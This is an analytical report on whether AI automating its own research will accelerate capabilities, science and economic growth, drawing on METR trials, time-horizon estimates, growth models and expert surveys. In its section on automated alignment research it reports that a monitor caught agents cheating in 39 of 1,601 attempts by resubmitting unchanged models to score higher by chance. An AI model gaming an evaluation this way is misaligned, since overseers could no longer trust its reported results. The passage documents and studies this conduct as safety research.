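The second is the effect of more labour on total research effort. If chips were a severe bottleneck, faster researchers would have made little difference, yet progress roughly doubled. The formula for the maximum speed-up from unlimited labour, 2^(−1/ρ), gives a limit of 2 when ρ is −1 and 4 when ρ is −0.5. Doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which exceeds the first limit but not the second. The evidence would therefore rule out the tightest bottlenecks, but not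 one that stops the acceleration fairly soon.

Even this depends on Davidson's assumption that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic added chips along with labour, compute could have been a severe bottleneck despite the doubled pace, because the extra chips would have eased it. Anthropic's redacted figures on computing power could probably resolve much of this disagreement.

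In the third stage, research effort feeds back into capability. Davidson thinks this effect is only slightly stronger than he had believed. Some recent progress came from methods that turned out to be unusually productive, such as reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. He also warns that some new algorithms may work only with larger training runs, so progress could slow once companies stopped adding chips.

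Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion "still could go either way". He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project, which moved its dates earlier after METR's assessment. But he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating after that, and he doubts that society could cope with that pace.

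## Controlled trials and benchmarks of AI doing research

Anthropic's staff can estimate how much AI speeds them up, but nobody has observed how much they would have done in the same months without it. METR's view that AI explains most of the company's acceleration depends on a guess about that amount. A controlled trial randomly selects which work may use AI, and the rest of the work shows what people would have done without it. Tests of AI systems working alone usually compare them with people who attempt the same problem.

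### The developer trials

In its 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. Most tasks were meant to take an hour or two, and METR randomly chose which ones the developers could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had saved them 20%.

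The developers used models that are long obsolete, so the slowdown no longer applies, but their misjudgement still matters. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than the slowdown. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error in October 2026, the twelvefold speed-up they reported would really be about eightfold. The error may not stay proportional, though, and it could be larger for people who last worked without AI a year ago and have to make the comparison from memory.

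METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Data from | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 onwards | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
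| 47 new developers | August 2025 onwards | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect. But METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

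A few missing tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two like those described above, which take 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer almost three times as fast. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no effect. The example overstates the true gain in one way, because without AI the developer might never have done the 20-hour tasks.

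Working habits had also changed. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Others chose different kinds of task because they had AI, or produced work of different quality. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated an overall speed-up of about 6%, or 20% under assumptions about the missing work chosen to favour a large effect. Even 20% is far smaller than the speed-up Anthropic's staff reported a year later, though they had much better models.

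This kind of trial is the best method for measuring AI's effect on programmers, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it "now unreliable". The report still concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. METR could assign everyone the same fixed tasks so that developers couldn't hold any back, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. METR has also turned to surveys, which it considers "flawed but useful", and asks separately about speed and about the value of what people produce.

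### How long a task AI can finish

Time horizons avoid the problem of recruiting people who will work without AI, because the AI system works alone. METR records how long people take to do a set of tasks, has each model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

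To estimate a model's time horizon, h, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 it released an expanded set and re-estimated h for 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Within weeks, though, the best models could do nearly all the tasks in the new set too.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. Even its lower end was above the 4.5 hours that the OECD's fastest scenario implied for March 2026, so AI capabilities had probably already passed that scenario. But the estimate is much too imprecise to show whether the doubling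 time has changed.

In November METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon has already reached the top of the range Cotra gave in January for the end of 2026, which was 15 to 40 hours with a median of 24.

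Comparing the 12 hours in February with the 40 in November is almost worthless, because METR changed the tasks in between and the February figure was very uncertain. Taken at face value, the increase is fewer than two doublings, which is slower than one every 3.6 months.

Longer tasks will not fully solve the problem, because someone has to determine how long they take humans. At the $150 an hour METR paid in 2025, one human attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $6,000, and METR would need many attempts at many tasks. It has therefore estimated many of the longest times instead of measuring them. Errors in those estimates directly affect the time horizons calculated for the strongest models.

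A model with a time horizon of a week also can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

The most direct test of automated research so far concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

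For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's scores and code, but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

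The agents made progress on all ten faults. The best method closed 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on tests of reward hacking, 82% on deception and 26% on sycophancy. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not known about and to models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents are unlikely to have merely found tricks for passing particular tests.

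Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also had very little to beat on three of the seven faults, where no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

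In a second comparison, which is more informative about the value of human guidance, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agent choose its own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. A good first choice matters little when an agent can test an idea in half an hour, because it can recover quickly from a bad start.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment closer to the research feedback loop. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early, partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same automated audit that supplied the final score, whereas Anthropic had to train the model for many other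 purposes too.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts produced a reported result. An earlier experiment by Anthropic also went well on a measurable problem. Nine agents closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct answers, for about $18,000.

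### Judging which research is worth doing

AI systems do much worse when no program can score the result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI systems could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

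Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, which suggests that strength on other tests doesn't guarantee good judgement of research. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

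Part of the gap may be easy to close. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall average of 60% implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. On those pairs, models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more closely, although they had been instructed not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on them by 17 points.

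The researchers' judgments are also a shaky standard. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so for most pairs of proposals there may be no expert consensus for a model to learn. Nobody carried out the research to see which proposals were better, so a model could in principle score badly because its taste was better than the researchers'.

Other evidence makes that unlikely. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with human papers published in 2026. The models proposed the same topics and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success. Proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, the opposite of what one would expect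 if the models were finding opportunities that people had missed.

METR's November update included similar tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In these studies, AI fairly consistently did well on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which are also the tasks companies can most easily train models on, and poorly on tasks where a person has to judge it. There are exceptions, such as the failures of OpenAI's agents on inference code.

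### Would weak judgement stop the loop?

Poor judgement wastes experiments. A rough estimate of how many rests on three assumptions: one proposal in ten would work, a company screens proposals before testing them, and accuracy on TASTE carries over to accepting or rejecting single proposals. The last column also uses Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power for experiments, with research labour held fixed.

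| Who screens the proposals | Accuracy | Experiments per success | Pace compared with expert screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researchers | 77% | 3.7 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 7 | 73% |
| A coin toss | 50% | 10 | 61% |

Screening proposals by coin toss instead of by experts would slow progress by about 40%, and 2.7 times as much research labour would make up the loss. Even if only one proposal in a hundred worked, the coin toss would require only 3.3 times as many experiments as expert screening. A company with abundant automated labour could therefore probably make up for weak screening. The loss would be much larger if chips were a tight bottleneck, because extra labour could not make up for wasted experiments.

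The company could also leave the choice to people. In the TASTE study, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so one person could screen nearly 50 in a working day. That is slower than an AI agent but faster than running most experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, even though the models there presumably had no better judgement.

Screening can't help if none of the proposals is good. If AI systems only rearrange known methods, research could speed up until those methods run out, then stall until people think of new ones. *IdeaTaste* gives some reason to worry about this, although a field that advances largely by trial and error may need fewer original ideas than its researchers think. Running out of methods seems to be the most plausible way for weak judgement to halt the loop.

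Mistakes are more dangerous when nobody can reliably check the results. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that agents without a good filter could scale up flawed methods instead of useful science. If a conclusion depends on seven findings, and each has a 10% chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all seven are sound is only 48%. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that unnoticed errors in automated safety research could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone.

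Weak judgement is less of a problem for research that makes AI more capable, because a company can usually measure whether a new model writes better code or solves harder problems. Some safety failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test of a remedy would be slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues expect that automated alignment research may therefore progress more slowly than capabilities research. Weak judgement could hold back safety research while leaving much of the acceleration intact.

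## Whether faster AI speeds up other science, industry and growth

Official forecasts cover medicine, energy, transport and whole economies, where progress needs more than better algorithms. So far, AI has transformed parts of mathematics but has had little visible effect on economic growth.

### Narrow and broad capability

The research feedback loop needs only the narrow capability to improve algorithms, while economic output depends on broad capability, which improves as a by-product.

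Suppose that each time algorithms become twice as efficient, their efficiency starts to grow 20% faster. Broad capability will speed up too if it gains as much from each improvement as before. But if those gains shrink by 25% with each doubling, broad capability will grow at 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times its previous rate. The skills that most employers need would then improve more slowly even as algorithms improved faster.

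Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They suggest that a shortage of data could keep it narrow, because results are much harder to check on a hospital ward than in a program. The acceleration would extend beyond AI research to mathematics and most programming, where results are also easy to check.

Narrow progress could still be useful elsewhere. An AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while it works. Either would help with jobs that have little data.

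There is some evidence of a widening gap between AI's abilities on checkable and open-ended tasks, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper did pass peer review, but only at a conference workshop, where standards are usually lower.

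### The weak-link argument

Steps that AI can't speed up limit other projects just as they limit AI research, even if AI is broadly capable. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 60 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes six days and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5 times. Halving the time for the other steps would help more than any further improvement in AI, because it would cut the project from 46 days to 26.

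Economists call the slow steps weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The calculation for a whole economy also has to allow for substitution, because people can use more of what has become cheap. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if machines could do some share *s* of the economy's work, measured by cost, in unlimited quantities. Output would be multiplied by

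(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At zero, the economy needs each kind of work in fixed proportions, so more of one kind alone adds nothing to output. At 1 or above, enough of one kind of work can make up for any shortage of the others. The table shows how much output would rise.

| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
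|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so in their model unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. Even if machines did 95% of all work in unlimited quantities, the economy would be only about 3.6 times as large.

These gains are remarkably small and depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Such estimates come from economies in which machines took over tasks gradually. People might find more ways around a shortage of human work if machine work were almost free, and the table shows how much that could change the gains.

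### From weak links to growth forecasts

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a model where machines take over tasks in both production and research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes full automation as their condition for explosive growth. Rapid progress on some tasks can't keep the whole economy accelerating while other essential tasks lag behind. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) similarly says that the sectors that are hardest to improve limit growth in their model.

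Jones and Tonetti turn the argument into a forecast, using a model in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. In the model, productivity grows mainly because tasks move from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which have improved at least three percentage points a year faster. They calculate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

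In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, and growth in income per person rises only from about 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Simulated income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

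The slow future has a weaker basis in history than it seems to. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The problem with the fast future is that it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the historical US rate.

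Other researchers have argued that growth could become explosive if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti list Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among them. The reasoning is that an economy can build more machines but not more people, so if machines could do every task, output would depend only on how many machines there were and how productive they were.

Full automation could quickly raise growth. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year to wear, and has capital worth 2.5 years of output, so its capital grows by 20 ÷ 2.5 − 5 = 3% a year. Under full automation, machines that were twice as productive would double output and investment, so capital would grow by 11% a year. With machines four times as productive, capital would grow by 27% a year. Better machines would also speed up the research that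 improves them. Land, energy and raw materials could still limit growth, though at much higher levels of output.

At the other extreme, Jones and Tonetti report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. For example, if AI affected 5% of the economy's work and cut its cost by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75% over the decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and arrived at 0.7 points a year, which would add about 7% over ten years.

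These estimates differ mainly in whether and how soon AI will take over the remaining human tasks. Acemoglu assumes AI will affect a small part of the economy within ten years and leaves out any acceleration of science. The forecasts of explosive growth assume AI will eventually do everything, including research. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

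Some of the disagreement is only about timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's analysis but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, enough to double an economy in under three years. It differs mainly because it expects automation to happen sooner than Jones considers possible. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) instead concludes from Jones's essay that AI will have only modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two, even though Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very fast.

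Forecasters may not be able to tell early enough from growth statistics how far automation will go. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, growth looks about the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% always need people. Growth accelerates gently at first in both cases, and the paths separate only when the economy gets close to the last few tasks. Forecasters would learn more by watching which tasks still need people than by watching GDP.

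*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last of these tasks will be checking AI's work. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is human oversight could limit the rest. How much this matters depends on the field, because some results are far easier to check than others.

### Mathematics, proteins and drugs

Mathematics, which needs no physical testing, has sped up the most. In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* cited the solution of several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as a sign of what GPT-5.2 could do. Some of those problems are hard and some are fairly minor. By the summer, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had apparently resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. That problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize.

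On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Automatic checking may have saved years, since referees might have needed that long to check a conventional proof of that length.

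The proof will affect technology more slowly, if at all. Mathematicians had already derived many results by assuming the hypothesis was true, and these are now theorems, but none of them makes a product cheaper. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, had warned in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. People may need to understand a proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere, and a computer's certificate does not help them understand it.

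Protein design needs laboratory tests, but fairly simple ones. In November 2026 OpenAI had its GPT-6.2 model design proteins to attach to five chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and select candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026). At that rate, a laboratory would test about nine designs for each success, on average. If every design had the same chance, testing 20 would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one that bound. But some targets are much harder than others, so a difficult one might require far more tests.

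At that success rate, testing costs money but is not much of a barrier, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. But a protein that binds perfectly can still fail as a drug because it is toxic, breaks down too quickly or has no effect on the disease.

Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments that AI systems choose, could relieve some of the bottleneck in biology. They help most when experiments can run side by side. Automation doesn't make cells grow faster, so if each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the last, a robot can complete only about 52 rounds a year, however many variants it tries in each. Better AI could still reduce the number of rounds needed by choosing more informative experiments, which may be its larger contribution.

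Drug development also needs tests in people. OpenAI says it takes 10 to 15 years on average to go from identifying a drug's target to approval in the United States. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

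That puts approval in about 2029 or 2030, and AI models released in the meantime can do little to bring it forward. Suppose a drug normally takes 12 years, five of them before the first human trial. If AI cut those five years to one, the drug would still take eight. Even a very fast research loop is therefore unlikely to invalidate a forecast of which drugs patients will be taking in 2032, because most of those drugs are already in trials.

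The calculation understates what AI could do for medicine because it counts only time. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If better AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs, although none would arrive sooner. Companies could also run more trials at once if they had enough money and patients. A long-range health forecast could therefore be right about the first few years but much too cautious about the 2040s.

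### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues extend the weak-link argument from laboratories to society. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, made the original case in 2025. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind invention.

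Law and public opinion can hold back a technology that already works. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Improving the advice or the cars would not necessarily remove these obstacles.

But they don't think such obstacles are fixed. They complain that discussion of AI and medicine often ends once someone points out that clinical trials take years. They want to go on to ask how much of the work simulated testing could replace, or whether regulators could run the process differently. On this view, changing the rules for drug trials could speed up medicine more than the next generation of AI models would.

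AI could also speed up adoption. Chan and colleagues note that it might help society adapt to risks faster, and the same could apply to its benefits. AI agents can write the software that connects a new system to an old one, translate records and train staff. A more capable system may also need less adaptation. A firm has to redesign its work around a tool that only drafts text, whereas a system that can do a whole job could use the same computers and instructions as the person who did it before. New firms can build around AI from the start, and their competitors may then have to follow.

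People have started using AI quickly. The Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, cites surveys in which 55% of Americans used AI by August 2025 and 78% of businesses had adopted it in 2024. It finds that businesses adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage. But a company can count as an adopter even if only a few employees use a chatbot. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

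Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may be poor judges of this, but a large effect on their own firm would be hard to miss.

Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, divides firms into three groups, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Most have not used AI on any scale. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use it and have yet to see results. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Furman thinks productivity would keep rising even if the models stopped improving, because firms use only a fraction of what existing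 models can do.

Suppose AI raises output by 20% in 10% of the economy, for a total gain of 2%. Doubling the gain in those firms would raise the total to 4%, but extending the original gain to 30% of the economy would raise it to 6%. Wider adoption can therefore add more than better models while so few firms use AI well. So a sudden acceleration in AI research might have little effect on output for a few years, unless the new models were much easier to adopt.

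The argument from slow adoption is strongest for hospitals, courts and other organisations that face strict rules and little competition, and weakest for software companies, which can change how they work within months. Its conclusions about the next few years fit the evidence well. Over 20 years, it assumes that organisations will still have to learn to use AI, which is less certain.

### What has reached the growth figures

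AI's measurable effect on the economy so far comes mainly from building data centres and the accompanying stock market boom. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without them. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. This raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because imported equipment, which doesn't add to US output, accounted for spending equal to about 1% of GDP. Including the rise in share prices, the effect was about 0.6%.

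Some better-known figures are very different. The Richmond Fed cites a calculation that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Such calculations can count imported chips toward growth without subtracting them as imports. They also assume that the money and workers would otherwise have been idle, but Furman found that other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

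Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone finds a good use for it, so even the 0.3% is not evidence that AI makes the economy more productive. The effect also fades when building stops. The spending pays for more computing power for AI, but it can speed up other industries only if they use the results.

The evidence that AI has raised productivity is weak. American workers' output per hour has grown by about 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or roughly 14% in total. Furman told 冯 that AI might account for about half a percentage point of that total, and later called the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent improvement mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, found no contribution from total factor productivity in 2024 and 2025 and calculated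 that it fell in 2026.

GDP misses some of AI's benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that chatbots were worth substantially more to users than the companies earned from them. A mathematical proof adds nothing to GDP when it appears, and a drug in trials counts only as spending. But if AI had already made most firms much more productive, some of the gain should be visible in output per hour.

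These measurements don't rule out a large effect later. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, with most of the transition still to come. Furman's best guess is that productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, well below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. After 20 years, even that increase would leave output per hour about 22% higher than an official projection based on the old rate.

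## Current expert surveys and timeline models

Projections of economic growth depend partly on how fast AI will improve, and forecasters' timelines differ by decades. In spring 2026 the median member of a large expert panel expected human-level AI around 2050. In November a group of specialist modellers gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

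### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has regularly surveyed a standing panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

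Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, covered AI research and whether it might set off an explosion in capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the main results.

| Question | Starting value | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, by the end of 2030 | about 7% | 33% |
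| Top AI companies' valuation per employee, end of 2030 | $14.2 million | $20 million |
| Share of new hires at 15 large technology companies with up to a year's experience, 2040 | 7% | 7.8% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres, end of 2030 | 36 GW (2024) | 92 GW |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | None yet | 2032 |

These questions are only indirectly about the feedback loop, but most of the forecasts are for fairly steady growth. The valuation forecast, for example, is for growth of about 7% a year. That is hard to reconcile with AI soon taking over most of these companies' research, unless investors had already priced it in.

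The median expert forecast a programming score of 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance is less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

Something similar happened in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success instead of the usual 50%. That horizon stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

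The experts' longer-run forecast seems even more cautious. Their median forecast was an eight-hour horizon by 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take about two and a half years or more. Their median forecast for 2026 implied a doubling in seven months. The two medians may come from different people, but together they suggest that many panellists expected a sharp slowdown.

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050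 and the superforecasters' was 2047. With the 20% chance that it does not happen before 2100 included, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s.

Asking what panellists will agree on can cause confusion. In a Forecasting Research Institute report, Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid. The institute revised the report after critics pointed out the error.

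### Six years of progress in two

The most direct forecast of acceleration comes from a small pilot that METR (2025) ran with the institute. It asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

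The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. The qualifying period would have to start by January 2027, so a rapid acceleration in 2028 might come too late to count.

METR also asked participants to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, and the medians became 20.5% and 18%. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement, but nearly all the change came from superforecasters. With only eight experts, the median falls between the fourth and fifth answers, so one changed answer could have moved it noticeably.

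Events since then have made the outcome more likely, though it is hard to say by how much. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled since 2024–25, when progress on Epoch AI's index was already faster than before reasoning models. The current pace could therefore be three or more times the 2018–2024 average. But a benchmark index doesn't measure effective compute, and the acceleration would also have to last two years for the outcome to occur.

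### What researchers said in 2025

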